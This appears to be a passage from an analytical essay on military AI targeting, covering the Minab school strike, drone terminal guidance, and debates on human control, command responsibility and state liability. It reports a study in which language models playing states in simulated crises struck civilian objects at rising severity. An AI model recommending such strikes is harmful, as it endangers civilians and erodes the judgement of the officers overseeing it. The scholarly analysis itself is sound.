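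Whoever approved the school as a target seems to have met the formal requirement. American practice calls for vetting, legal review and normally the approval of a three-star commander, although in March the Post could not establish who had given it. In a letter to the defence secretary, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) described the school as having been on "lists of verified targets". The Decoder reports that people had reviewed the building several times without updating the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. In reviews of this kind, several people read the same entry. They could confirm that a Revolutionary Guard facility was worth attacking, but they needed a recent picture or the analyst's note to check whether the building still was one.

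A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike and another on the same day, which killed 22 people in Lamerd, were war crimes, as reported in the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report.

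The Pentagon's own report on the Iran school strike had been almost complete for months. In July, senators demanded the full, unredacted investigation in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials were planning in October to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, while the department maintained that the investigation was continuing. Congress, which could act as a forum in Bovens's sense, was still asking for an explanation. The report might also show whether Maven displayed the age of the record and what, if anything, Claude did with it.

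### Drones that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, the pressure to do without a human comes more from jamming than from the number of targets. The pilot of a small attack drone steers by a video link, which often fails in the last few hundred metres, where the drone flies low and close to enemy jammers. Some drones therefore carry software for the final approach. The pilot selects a vehicle on the screen, the software locks on to its image, and the drone continues by itself if the link fails.

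A drone of this kind is not an autonomous weapon system as defined earlier, because a person chose the particular vehicle. The pilot's approval also matters a great deal, because the pilot has just seen what the drone is about to hit. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. At the rate assumed earlier for requisitioned buses, the chance that a vehicle returns to civilian use in that time is about 1 in 1,900. The software could still lose the vehicle behind smoke and lock onto a similar one next to it, or soldiers could put up their hands in the last seconds, when nobody can call the drone off.

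But if the drone loses its link before the pilot has chosen a target, and then searches for whatever looks like a military vehicle, the pilot has approved only a category and a place, as the commander did with the bus. The same drone could work either way depending on its software, and neither a victim nor an inspector could easily tell which from the wreckage. Much of the public information about these drones comes from manufacturers and soldiers, and it is a weak basis for estimating how often the drones attack targets that no person selected. Manufacturers do not always play down the danger, however. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed by Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, saw what happened in Minab as a familiar hazard of semi-autonomous warfare.

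### What language models advise

Lavender and the Gospel produce lists of targets, but armed forces are also trying out language models that propose whole courses of action. One American project, Thunderforge, is meant to draft operational plans and test them in automated war games, with a human overseeing the results. If an officer's job is to approve or reject such proposals, it matters what the models tend to propose.

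In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested three models that were publicly available at the time: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. The models played the countries involved in 90 simulated crises, set in three regions, and chose their actions over many turns. Drinkall counted how often they attacked civilian objects and objects with both civilian and military uses. Each strike also had a score for expected civilian casualties, which Drinkall adapted from a measure in military doctrine.

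All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. They differed a good deal:

| | Gemini 2.5 | LLaMA 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of civilian strikes per simulation | 0.90 | 3.47 |
| Average casualty score | 17.6 | 28.4 |

The average casualty score also rose from 16.5 in the early turns of the crises to 27.7 in the late turns. An officer who compares each proposal with the one before it might notice nothing unusual, even though by the end the software would be recommending strikes about two-thirds more harmful than at the start.

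Drinkall does not claim that the results predict how systems adapted for military use would behave, and the models are now well behind the best available. The models also acted on their own in the simulations, so the study does not measure how many of the bad proposals a human would have stopped. The results do support the narrower claim that whoever buys the software influences which options reach the officer, since the choice between two well-known products changed the number of civilian strikes almost fourfold in this test. Procurement staff, who do not approve targets, normally make that choice.

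### Where the saved time goes

Admiral Cooper argued that software lets leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Whether the decisions are smarter depends on how staff use the time saved. If preparing a target takes one analyst two hours, ten analysts working ten hours each can prepare 50. If software cuts the work to six minutes per target, they can prepare 1,000 in the same time, or prepare the same 50 and spend almost two hours on each looking for reasons not to attack it. The second option would increase human control. Before the war with Iran, the Pentagon shortened target preparation and also cut the staff whose job was to look for reasons not to attack.

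Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Post that the biggest challenge had always been feeding the model current and accurate data, and that a faster war needs checks to catch mistakes. An older study of American drone operations in Pakistan and Afghanistan, which Ekelhof cites, supports his view. It found that reducing civilian casualties depended more on the whole process of an attack, including planning and training, than on the aircraft.

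After the strike on the school, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. This is the best argument so far for the software, since a tool that could compare the analyst's 2019 note with the target list might have prevented the strike. The functions will be less useful if officers stop checking for themselves because they expect the software to warn them, as some Central Command staff did in February, before the functions existed.

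## Is it a mistake to picture a human directing a separate machine?

Palantir's changes to Maven may also change how the officers who use it do their jobs. Scholars in science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society shape each other, think such effects undermine the usual way of talking about military AI. Demands for human control assume that a person has their own aims and judgement, and that a machine either carries these out or fails to. If the machine also affects what the person notices and considers urgent, it may be a mistake to ask how firmly the person directs it.

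### People and machines as one arrangement

Suchman and Weber argue in *Human–machine autonomies* (2016) that autonomy belongs to arrangements of people and machines, not to either alone. They trace the idea of an autonomous machine back to early cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. They also object to describing military automation as an advance that simply happens, because people bring it about and other people can intervene. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), a paper for diplomats in Geneva, Suchman defines autonomy as self-directed action, whether by humans, machines or complex systems that combine them.

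The part of this claim about machines is fairly easy to accept. Bode and Nadibaidze (2024), in *Human-machine Interaction in the Military Domain and the Responsible AI Framework*, point out that what looks like a machine's own decision depends on programmers, workers who label training data and the people whose data it is, all of whom are invisible by the time anyone uses the system. If a classifier mistakes a muddy village bus for a military one, somebody chose the training pictures that led to the mistake. Calling the weapon "autonomous" draws attention away from these people.

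In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz (2021) attacks what she calls the instrumental view, that technologies are neutral tools and users keep full control of them. This view works well enough for a rifle but less well for software that selects what its user sees. Schwarz cites Katherine Hayles's observation that digital assistants take over part of their users' remembering and route-finding, and make the users behave more alike. A driver who follows such an assistant has chosen the destination but may not know which other roads were available.

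Bode extends the idea using actor-network theory, which calls anything that takes part in a process, human or not, an "actant". On this view, agency lies in the relations between the participants rather than in the participants themselves.

That is more than the evidence requires. The surveillance drone, the road and the hot engine all contributed to the strike on the bus, but only the commander could have wondered whether two hours was too long. Her beliefs and options depended heavily on her equipment, but she still made the choice. Attributing it to the relation between her and the equipment adds nothing to the explanation.

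### Adding a machine changes the job

Armed forces often plan as if they could simply add human and machine abilities together. Schwarz quotes an American army engineer who compared ATLAS, a system that picks out possible targets for ground vehicle crews, to an extra soldier in the tank. A 2018 British defence paper made it a guiding principle to divide tasks by what humans and machines each do best. Bode connects this approach with the lists headed "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that have influenced engineers since at least the 1970s.

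Software can search enormous quantities of data, while people can judge context and admit that they don't know something. Bode, drawing on work by Sidney Dekker and David Woods, objects that such lists treat these strengths as fixed, when giving one task to a machine changes the tasks that remain. Suppose an analyst has spent months counting vehicles on the road in the bus case. The work is dull, but it has taught her when farmers go to market and when the road is empty. If software takes over the counting, her new job is to watch for its mistakes. People are bad at staying alert for rare errors, and she no longer picks up the knowledge that would help her recognise one.

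Bode therefore proposes a spectrum of distributed agency, the capacity to decide and act that arises when people and machines interact. Ways of working differ in how much they leave to human judgement and how much to the machine. Too much data, too little time and the wish to fight at machine speed all shift agency towards the machine. This effect can build up when one officer controls several systems that use each other's output.

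The spectrum runs from "human agency" to "machine agency", so it relies on the distinction that Bode criticises. She accepts this as a starting point because people and software process information differently. But the concession matters, because judging whether a staff has handed too much over to its software requires telling human and machine agency apart. It is also unclear how an army would place a way of working on the spectrum. Measures of how often people defer to a machine exist, but they do not show whether anyone used good judgement.

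### Eighty-three per cent

The Future Combat Air System shows how much an operator's choice can depend on decisions other people have already made. Germany, France, Spain and Belgium conceived it as a network of fighter aircraft, drones and shared data to enter service around 2040. Jens Hälterlein discusses the project in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), edited by Bächle and Bareis. In 2019, the research institute Fraunhofer FKIE and the manufacturer Airbus set up a panel to discuss the project's ethics, with members from German ministries, universities, think tanks and churches. The panel considers some machine autonomy unavoidable but thinks an informed and accountable operator can keep the whole system under control.

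In one scenario of a simulation called the Ethical AI Demonstrator, drones look for enemy air defences, and software labels the vehicles they film. On an aerial view, the software gives an 83 per cent probability that one vehicle is a Russian SA-22, which carries anti-aircraft missiles and guns. Red squares on an enlarged picture mark the "cannon" and "radar". Green ticks show that the target fits the rules of engagement and the signals intelligence. The operator can click to review or investigate the result before confirming it.

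This is a much better interface than a key and a blank screen. But if the operator investigates every labelled vehicle, he loses much of the speed for which the air force bought the software, and if he doesn't, he has to trust it. The explanation shows him that the software found a radar, but not why it classified that shape as a radar, or why the radar and cannon must belong to an SA-22 rather than another vehicle. Publishing the code and training data would not help him much, since he is unlikely to be a computer scientist.

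The scenario contains only two vehicles, both with high scores. On a busy street, the software would have to leave most vehicles unmarked, so someone would have to decide how high a score must be before a vehicle appears as a probable target. These invented numbers illustrate what depends on that decision. Drones film 600 vehicles, of which 40 belong to the enemy's air defences and the rest are lorries, buses and cars. The operator needs 30 seconds to investigate each vehicle.

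| Score needed | Vehicles highlighted | Air defences among them | Other vehicles among them | Air defences left unmarked | Time to investigate all highlighted vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 19 | 1 | 21 | 10 minutes |
| 70% | 30 | 27 | 3 | 13 | 15 minutes |
| 50% | 40 | 33 | 7 | 7 | 20 minutes |

With a threshold of 90 per cent, the operator almost never sees a wrong label, but more than half of the air defences are missing from his list and may shoot down an aircraft. At 50 per cent, the list includes most of the air defences, along with seven vehicles that he should not attack. Whoever set the threshold has weighed the lives of aircrew against the lives of people in lorries and buses. That choice shapes the operator's decisions, though his screen may not show that anyone made it.

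On the same numbers, the dilemma is less severe than it sounds. Investigating all 600 vehicles without software would take five hours, so an operator who carefully checks the 40 highlighted ones in twenty minutes still saves four hours and forty minutes. He loses his speed advantage only over an enemy who does not check. However, he has not looked at the other 560 vehicles, and checking the highlighted ones, however carefully, will not reveal what the software left out.

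The threshold also doesn't have to be arbitrary, since an air force can choose it for stated reasons, raise it near a town and record who approved it. The person who approves it would be setting limits in advance, which is a recognised form of control. So the example refutes the idea that the operator alone directs the attack, but several people may still direct it together, provided that whoever sets the threshold understands its effects and the operator knows what the threshold is.

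### Losing the ability to judge

Schwarz also worries about what happens to a person who works inside such a system. Her account of moral agency, like the theory of tracking and tracing, draws on Fischer and Ravizza. On this account, a moral agent must see herself as one, know enough to foresee the likely results of her actions, and decide by a process that is her own. Schwarz argues that AI-enabled weapons make each of these harder.

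Part of the difficulty is that people handle routine matters with quick, automatic reasoning, fitting fragments of information into a familiar story and ignoring what is missing. They can override this with slower deliberation, but they have little occasion to do so when a machine quickly offers an answer.

Operators also lack knowledge of the machine. An officer who receives a doubtful order from her commander usually knows something about his background and prejudices, so she has some basis for questioning it. But if software is worse at recognising people with darker skin, she may have no way to find out. Frequent updates can change the software's behaviour before she understands it well.

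Finally, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people might learn too late that they should have switched off a machine that works faster than they do. Schwarz adds that a system designed to predict and recommend creates a sense of urgency, because it presents the situation as something to act on rather than think about.

She fears that people who seldom make moral decisions will become worse at making them over the years. This would be a serious problem for rules that rely on a human safeguard, because an army could keep an officer in the loop for a decade and find that he can no longer make the moral decisions he is there to make.

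The argument that these systems hinder judgement while people are using them is well supported. It is plausible that the ability itself also decays, but Schwarz says only that this may happen and cites no study that followed officers over time. Researchers could test it by giving officers the same kind of difficult cases, without software, before they begin to use a targeting system and again two years later, and comparing them with officers who never used one. Software may also take over routine work and leave officers more time for hard cases. Whether they get worse or better at judging would then depend on what their superiors ask them to do with that time.

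Schwarz thinks "meaningful human control" can secure a legal minimum of human involvement and counter the idea that full autonomy is inevitable. But she doubts that anyone can have enough control over an intelligent weapon for a decision to kill to be morally meaningful.

### The soldier who does not exist

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, also challenges this picture, but he questions its view of the human. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that opponents of these weapons compare them with a human soldier who perceives the world accurately, thinks rationally, controls his anger and fear, and reliably acts on his decisions. No such soldier exists. Decades of psychological research have found that biases, strong emotions and physical limits distort people's decisions, and combat makes all of these worse. Heller expects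 that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with humanitarian law better than soldiers do.

Heller also denies that the weapons decide anything. They carry out targeting rules that people gave them, so when a weapon kills, the people who chose the rules have decided to kill. Bode and Nadibaidze make a similar point, that human work lies behind whatever the machine does, but they use it to argue that agency is spread across a whole system. Heller argues instead that nothing important has changed and that the weapon remains an instrument of human will. Schwarz rejects this view.

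Schwarz and Neil Renic, who teaches military ethics, replied in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) that the critics' case does not depend on an ideal soldier. They call humanity "an endless disappointment in war", but object that a machine cannot understand what a human life is worth or what it means to end one. They also deny that choosing a category of target in advance is the same as deciding to kill someone in front of you. Heller had compared autonomous weapons to "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at a place without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic answer that even those soldiers understand that they may be killing people.

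Their best point is that Heller idealises the machine. He cited a company's claim of 94.78 per cent accuracy as evidence that software recognises objects well. He relied on a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed guns in shopping malls and hotels as evidence that it can detect weapons. Some of their own pessimism about the technology quickly became outdated, such as the claim that AI is valuable mainly for narrow tasks in closed settings. But their objection to Heller's evidence does not depend on how good the technology has become, because success in a shopping mall is poor evidence of success against soldiers who are trying to hide.

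### The wrong comparison

Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, objected in the same 2025 exchange that humans and autonomous weapons are the wrong things to compare. Most armed forces plan to combine people with AI, and Britain calls this its default approach. When people and AI working together kill civilians, it can be hard to separate the human error from the machine's. Bo describes "forced" errors, in which a person makes the final mistake but earlier faults in the system made it inevitable. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado may well have made one. There are also no good statistics on how often soldiers hit the wrong target, and there is no agreement on what error rate would make a weapon unlawful.

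Bo also mentions a reversal of roles that Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke predict. Military planners like to imagine a "centaur", a human directing a team of robots. Sparrow and Henschke think a "minotaur", an AI directing a team of humans who carry out its choices, is more likely in many fields, because software is already better at planning than robots are at moving through rubble.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, partly agrees. He thinks companies' claims deserve suspicion and puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon. In his view, a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given kind of combat only if the weapon complies with the law at least as well as human soldiers would. Weapons might meet that standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in a crowded city. He adds that unreliable training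 is a problem for humans too, and that no exercise can make a soldier really afraid of dying.

He also disputes that humanitarian law always requires human understanding. Many of its rules depend on visible things, such as a uniform, a tank or a white flag. He concedes that some cases need judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns. The bus is one of those cases, because its shape did not show whose it was that afternoon.

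Heller thinks Bo is wrong to assume that AI software hampers the officer who uses it. He argues that accurate recommendations enable the officer to spare civilians. He concludes that we should want humans in the loop only when we cannot trust the machine. This assumes that a human in the loop makes an untrustworthy machine safer, which is true only if the human can catch its mistakes. The people in the drone experiments mostly didn't catch them.

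The dispute over performance could be settled by a practical test, but neither side has run one. Trabucco and Heller (2022) noted in *Beyond the Ban* that nobody had systematically compared the ability of soldiers and autonomous weapons to comply with the law. Bo's objection suggests a better comparison, in which an army would run the same exercise with a crew that has no software, a crew that has it, and the weapon alone, and count the unlawful attacks under each arrangement. The exercise should include cases in which an enemy deceives the sensors. The results would not persuade someone who thinks that no machine should kill a person, however accurate it is, and Schwarz and Renic seem to hold a view of this kind. Heller considers this view ethically indefensible if more civilians would die as a result.

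### From shared causes to shared blame

If agency is distributed, it is tempting to conclude that responsibility must be distributed too, or that it disappears. The reasoning would run like this:

1. People and machines brought about the strike together.
2. None of them could have brought it about alone.
3. So no single person is responsible for it.

Shared causation does not by itself remove responsibility. A man who sends poison by post could not have killed his victim without the chemist, the postal workers and the lorry, but he is still a murderer. Almost everything people do depends on other people and on equipment, so if shared causation removed responsibility, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything.

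A weaker conclusion, that responsibility is shared in proportion to each party's influence, does not follow either. Suppose the air force sets the threshold at 50 per cent, and the operator approves an attack on one of the seven wrongly highlighted vehicles, which turns out to be a bus full of villagers. Here are four versions of how it happened:

- The engineer knew from tests that buses often scored above 50 per cent, and told nobody.
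- The engineer warned the air force, but the squadron commander kept the low threshold to protect his pilots and forbade the operator to investigate vehicles because it took too long.
- The operator opened the enlarged picture, saw villagers at the windows and confirmed the attack anyway.
- Everyone tested, warned and checked as they should have, but smoke hid the windows and the rear half of the bus looked like a launcher.

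In each version, the software highlights the bus and a human confirms the attack. Yet the engineer is mainly to blame in the first, the commander in the second, the operator in the third and nobody in the fourth. Blame depends on what each of them knew, what they could have done and what their job required, not on how much of the decision went through the machine.

Distributed agency still matters because it affects whether people meet those conditions. For example, an operator cannot allow for a threshold they cannot see. The critics' work is therefore most useful as evidence about when people have an excuse. Bode uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they hardly controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. According to Bo, Elish found this in aviation, where automated systems increasingly took over control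 but investigators of some accidents kept blaming the pilot.

This is a powerful criticism of how institutions assign blame, and it depends on the ordinary idea of individual responsibility. Anyone who says the pilot was treated unfairly must think that blame should go to those who had the relevant knowledge and control. If no individual could ever deserve blame, blaming the pilot would be no worse than blaming the airline that bought the system.

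### What organisations already do

Long before AI, law and morality had to deal with arrangements that nobody fully controlled. For example, a nurse might give a patient ten times the right dose after a computer filled in the dose, a pharmacist did not read the label and a manager cut the night staff. An inquiry can ask what each person's job required, what they could have known and what they could have done about it. It may find one of them at fault, or several, or only the hospital, without assuming that anyone acted independently of the others or of the computer. Courts and inquiries treat companies, railways and armies in a similar way.

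The critics might answer that armies do this badly. Bo cites a description by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan of how a strike can kill civilians while everyone involved feels blameless. The specialist who estimated the casualties thinks the commander pressed him for a low number, while the commander thinks she relied on good information, so each can attribute the deaths to a mistake made elsewhere. This can happen without AI, so the fault lies with the institution and with the law's focus on intended harm. That supports Heller's claim that such gaps are not unique to autonomous weapons, but Bo is right that this is no reason to accept them.

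She also thinks the difficulty goes beyond the old problem of many hands, because people and AI keep changing each other. This is less distinctive than it sounds, since colleagues change each other too, and new recruits learn what their unit regards as normal. The more important difference is in delegation. When a commander hands a task to a lieutenant, the lieutenant takes on duties with it, and someone can later ask him why he did what he did. When the commander hands the task to software, nobody takes on those duties unless the army deliberately assigns them to someone, such as an officer who must know what the threshold is and justify it. The comparison with other organisations therefore shows that responsibility can survive in a complicated arrangement, but only if people assign it.

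### What the critics would do instead

None of these critics proposes that we stop holding people responsible. Suchman and Weber begin their chapter with the philosopher Karen Barad's claim that we are responsible for the world because we help shape the practices that make it. This is too broad to identify who wronged the passengers on the bus, since it applies to the commander, the manufacturer of the munition and the taxpayers who paid for it. The claim works better as a reason to intervene early, while people are still deciding what to build.

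Bode wants armed forces to map where people and AI interact, track whether decisions are shifting towards the machine over time, and then decide where such a shift is acceptable. She suggests the shift may be less of a problem when software processes data than when it nominates targets. Those decisions would form the basis for principles and practical guidelines, and the aim throughout would be to keep humans able to exercise their agency. Bode and Nadibaidze find the current language of "responsible AI" too vague for this, because governments can agree on the phrase while each defines it to suit itself.

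Before the strike on the school in Minab, a map of this kind could have revealed the unconnected databases and the reliance on Maven to flag old records. Asking the usual question of whether a human approved the target would not have revealed either problem.

But a map records only who did what and who influenced whom. To show that someone did wrong, an investigator must also show that this person ought to have acted differently and could have. That judgement rests on the familiar ideas of duty, knowledge and control, applied to many more people than the operator at the screen. The critics rely on the same ideas when they condemn a design choice or defend an operator against unfair blame. They have discredited the habit of looking for all the knowledge and control in one person at the moment of the attack. But if only the arrangement acts, it is hard to explain why the squadron commander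 who forbade the checks should answer for what happened to the bus, while the operator who obeyed him perhaps should not.

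## Who can be held to account in law, in the chain of command and in industry?

A squadron commander who forbids his operator to check targets seems plainly at fault, but a court could convict him only if a prosecutor proved every element of a defined crime. After a strike like the one on the bus, the law also allows the prosecution of a superior, a claim against the state or a lawsuit against the company that made the weapon. Each route has its own requirements, and all of them could fail to hold anyone accountable for the nine deaths.

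### What a prosecutor must prove

War crimes are serious violations of international humanitarian law for which individuals are criminally liable. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, explains that they require a wilful act, which usually means an intentional or reckless one. A reckless person knowingly accepts a risk, while a negligent one overlooks a risk she should have foreseen. The ICRC, in its commentary on the 1977 protocol, counts recklessness, but not ordinary negligence, as wilful, though it adds that failing to seek precise information deserves at least disciplinary punishment.

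The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets a stricter test. Unless another provision applies, the accused must have acted with intent and knowledge, which requires that she meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow "in the ordinary course of events". Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reads this as excluding recklessness. It notes that in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, the court refused to widen liability to foreseen risks.

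The difference matters for the bus. At the rate assumed earlier, by which ten per cent of requisitioned buses return to civilian use each hour, the chance that this one had done so by 15.20 was about 18 per cent. The verdict depends on what the commander knew about that risk:

| What she knew when she launched | If the crime requires intent and knowledge | If recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
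| Villagers would be on the bus | Guilty | Guilty |
| The bus had an 18 per cent chance of being civilian by then | Probably not guilty | Guilty if the risk was unjustifiable |
| Nothing about buses going back, because she never asked | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Nothing, although she asked everyone who might know | Not guilty | Not guilty |

People who use autonomous weapons will seldom want to kill civilians. More often, they will do wrong by taking risks with civilians' lives. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap* (2021), Bo therefore argues that the mental element of the war crime of attacking civilians should include some kinds of risk-taking. This would better capture what is criminal about knowingly accepting that civilians may die.

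She also finds that even this lower standard would often fail when people work with AI, because the work changes what they know and notice. A duty officer who firmly believes that his software has screened out civilians is not aware of any risk that he could accept, so stronger automation bias gives him a better defence.

Punishing negligence would remove that defence. Crootof opposes this, because lethal accidents are so common in war that "every commander would be a war criminal". She expects that prosecutors would then bring hardly any cases, or would seem to choose them for political reasons. It would also be hard to justify punishing the careless use of an autonomous weapon but not the equally careless use of a gun. But she notes that Azerbaijan and the Netherlands already allow prosecutions for negligent war crimes, and that American military law punishes culpably negligent killing.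 Given these laws, a narrow offence of gross carelessness might be workable, even if it were not called a war crime.

A prosecutor must also prove that the accused carried out the attack and caused the harm. Bo cites Paola Gaeta, who doubts that a strike resulting from a system's failure counts as the user's act. The munition that hit the bus did not fail, so this argument would not help the commander much. Causation would probably depend on whether she could have foreseen the result, which again depends on what she knew about buses.

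### Failing to stop an attack

As machines take over more of the targeting, people will increasingly supervise attacks instead of carrying them out. Bo expects prosecutors to pursue those who fail to intervene. Many national laws allow this through "commission by omission", under which a person who had a duty to prevent a crime, and could have done so, is liable as if she had committed it. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* (2023) illustrates Bo's argument with a weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead targets a bus full of civilians.

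In our bus case, the commander had a legal duty to cancel the attack once the bus was civilian again, but she couldn't because she had no link to the munition. A duty officer with a clear picture, a working link and forty seconds to act would have had both the duty and the ability. This gives armies a bad incentive to buy munitions without links, since doing so protects their officers from this charge. Bo proposes a treaty obligation to keep weapons under human control, which would make it unlawful to give up the ability to intervene.

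According to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), the 1977 protocol obliges states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act, but the position under the Rome Statute is less certain.

### Why a weapon is not a subordinate

Command responsibility is a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. It seems a natural solution, because armies already hold officers responsible for people who act out of their sight. A prosecutor generally has to prove four things:

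1. A subordinate committed a crime.
2. The superior had effective control over the subordinate.
3. The superior knew, or had reason to know, of the crime.
4. The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

The case against the commander fails because a munition has no intentions, so it cannot commit a war crime that she should have prevented. Her effective control is also doubtful, since nobody can punish a munition and she could not recall this one. To establish knowledge, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". Crootof argues that a weapon's general unpredictability cannot be enough, because human soldiers are unpredictable too and commanders would then always be on notice about them.

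Marco Sassòli, whom Crootof cites, thinks a commander's responsibility for an autonomous weapon is closer to direct responsibility. This fits the bus case, in which the commander launched the attack herself. Command responsibility is more useful against her superiors. If a general learns that she launches munitions recklessly but does nothing about it, the doctrine applies in the usual way, with her as the subordinate.

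Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, use the war in Gaza as a case study and propose that judges adapt the doctrine by recognising "digital subordinates". Their approach could make a senior officer criminally liable who knew that a system marked the wrong person one time in ten and kept it in use without further checks. It would change little for the commander in the bus case, who had no warning and no means of intervening. Crootof would object that if no human subordinate has to be guilty, the superior's offence is really negligence.

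### What commanders feel and what others expect of them

In *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, Oimann and Salatino (2025) think that extending command responsibility to machines is sound in theory. Their doubts come from psychology, particularly experiments by Emilie Caspar and colleagues on the "sense of agency", the feeling of being the author of one's own actions.

In a 2018 experiment, volunteers took turns as a commander, an agent and a victim, and the commander told the agent to give the victim painful shocks. The researchers measured the sense of agency, or feeling of authorship, indirectly by asking people how much time had passed between an action and its result, which seems shorter to people who act for themselves. Agents had a weaker sense of agency when they followed orders than when they chose freely, and commanders had a weaker one when they gave orders than when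 they gave the shocks themselves.

In a second study, in 2021, brain scans showed that among people who were free to choose, those who gave the shocks themselves had more activity in areas linked to empathy than those who left the act to someone else. Yet commanders rated themselves as more responsible when they gave orders to a robot than to a person.

Kneer and Christen surveyed outsiders about a scenario based on Sparrow's surrendering soldiers. German and American participants held a commander more responsible for sending an autonomous aircraft than for sending a human pilot, while Japanese participants held the commander equally responsible in both cases. But participants blamed the commander who sent the machine less than a human pilot who carried out the attack. Oimann and Salatino conclude that some of the pilot's responsibility does not transfer to anyone. They fear that commanders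 may come to use machines as scapegoats and may delegate more to them for that reason.

The idea of leftover responsibility assumes that the total blame should be the same whether a pilot or a machine carries out the attack. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, whom Oimann and Salatino cite, see no good reason to assume this. If the pilot did something wrong that no human did when the machine attacked, there is less wrongdoing to blame anyone for in the machine's attack.

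Oimann and Salatino do not reject the doctrine, because people can be responsible without feeling responsible. Their example is Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom an American military commission sentenced to death for his troops' atrocities in the Philippines. The verdict was controversial because nobody had shown that he ordered or knew of the crimes, not because he felt innocent. Experiments in which volunteers give shocks in a laboratory are also weak evidence about trained officers. But they do suggest that armies should not rely on a commander's conscience to make her careful with a machine that acts out of her sight.

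### The state without a culprit

A state can be responsible for a strike even if no individual is guilty. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin (2022) explains that a state is responsible for conduct that the law attributes to it and that breaches one of its international obligations. The state's agents need not have intended harm or been at fault, unless the obligation itself requires intent or fault.

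States can act only through people, however, so Boutin looks for human conduct that contributed to the breach. The more autonomous the system, the further back she looks:

| How the system works | Whose conduct makes it the state's act |
|---|---|
| The operator sees the target and the software only assists | The operator's |
| The system acts alone once someone activates it | That of the people who chose to deploy it and set its limits |
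| The operator approves recommendations but can hardly assess them | The operator's, or that of the people who adopted the system |
| A future system acts as an independent agent | Possibly nobody's, in which case the system might itself count as the state's agent |

Boutin is reluctant to rely on the last possibility because it would treat machines as agents in their own right. The munition in the bus case operates on its own after launch, so the state would be responsible for the commander's decision and settings. Boutin finds no responsibility gap for states, and *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) likewise argues that military AI raises no unique issues under this branch of law.

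A state can also be responsible before anyone dies. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Boutin adds that a state must ask suppliers for the information it needs, test what it buys and stop developing a system that cannot be made to comply with the law. A state may also share responsibility for its allies' attacks. If it supplies software-generated targets to a partner that it knows will strike without checking them, it may be assisting a violation. A state responsible for a violation must end it, repair the harm and, where appropriate, offer guarantees against repetition.

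The school in Minab shows the advantage of this route. The UN mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. That finding concerns what the state's forces did as a whole, so it does not depend on which analyst, programmer or commander should have caught the mistake.

A state can be responsible for a violation even when no individual is guilty, but it is not responsible for lawful harm. If the commander in the bus case took every feasible precaution and reasonably expected only soldiers, a government could argue that she complied with the law and that the state therefore owes nothing.

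### Two schools and two pilots

Victims of lawful attacks already have no remedy, even when no AI is involved. In the Lieber Institute's *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC* (LOAC is the law of armed conflict), the law professor Chris Jenks imagines a commander who weighs the harm to civilians, then sends a crewed aircraft and an uncrewed one with AI on identical missions. Each destroys a military target and kills the same number of people nearby. If both attacks are lawful, neither group of victims has a remedy, and Jenks asks why anyone should judge the attack with AI differently.

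Jenks then supposes that the pilot and the AI each mistake a school for an enemy command post. The pilot may have made an honest mistake, for which nobody is criminally liable. Even when a combat incident involves only humans, investigators often cannot establish who was responsible. The Pentagon's ethical principles, by contrast, make humans responsible for the "outcomes" of AI. Jenks suspects that people expect someone to be at fault when a machine makes a mistake, although they would accept that nobody is when a pilot does.

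Heller uses the same baseline. He thinks an accountability gap from autonomous weapons would matter only if it were larger than the one that armies of human soldiers already produce. His examples of the existing gap are a normally reliable missile that malfunctions and a soldier who sincerely mistakes a vehicle for an enemy tank.

Crootof's emphasis has also changed. In 2016 she argued that autonomous weapons create a new gap, because they can seriously violate the law without anyone acting wilfully. Her second article called *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) starts from the claim that the law of armed conflict "has a built-in accountability gap". The second claim is stronger, because a pilot's sincere mistake can also lead to an attack on civilians with nobody guilty of a crime. AI therefore did not create this kind of gap, though it may make such cases more common.

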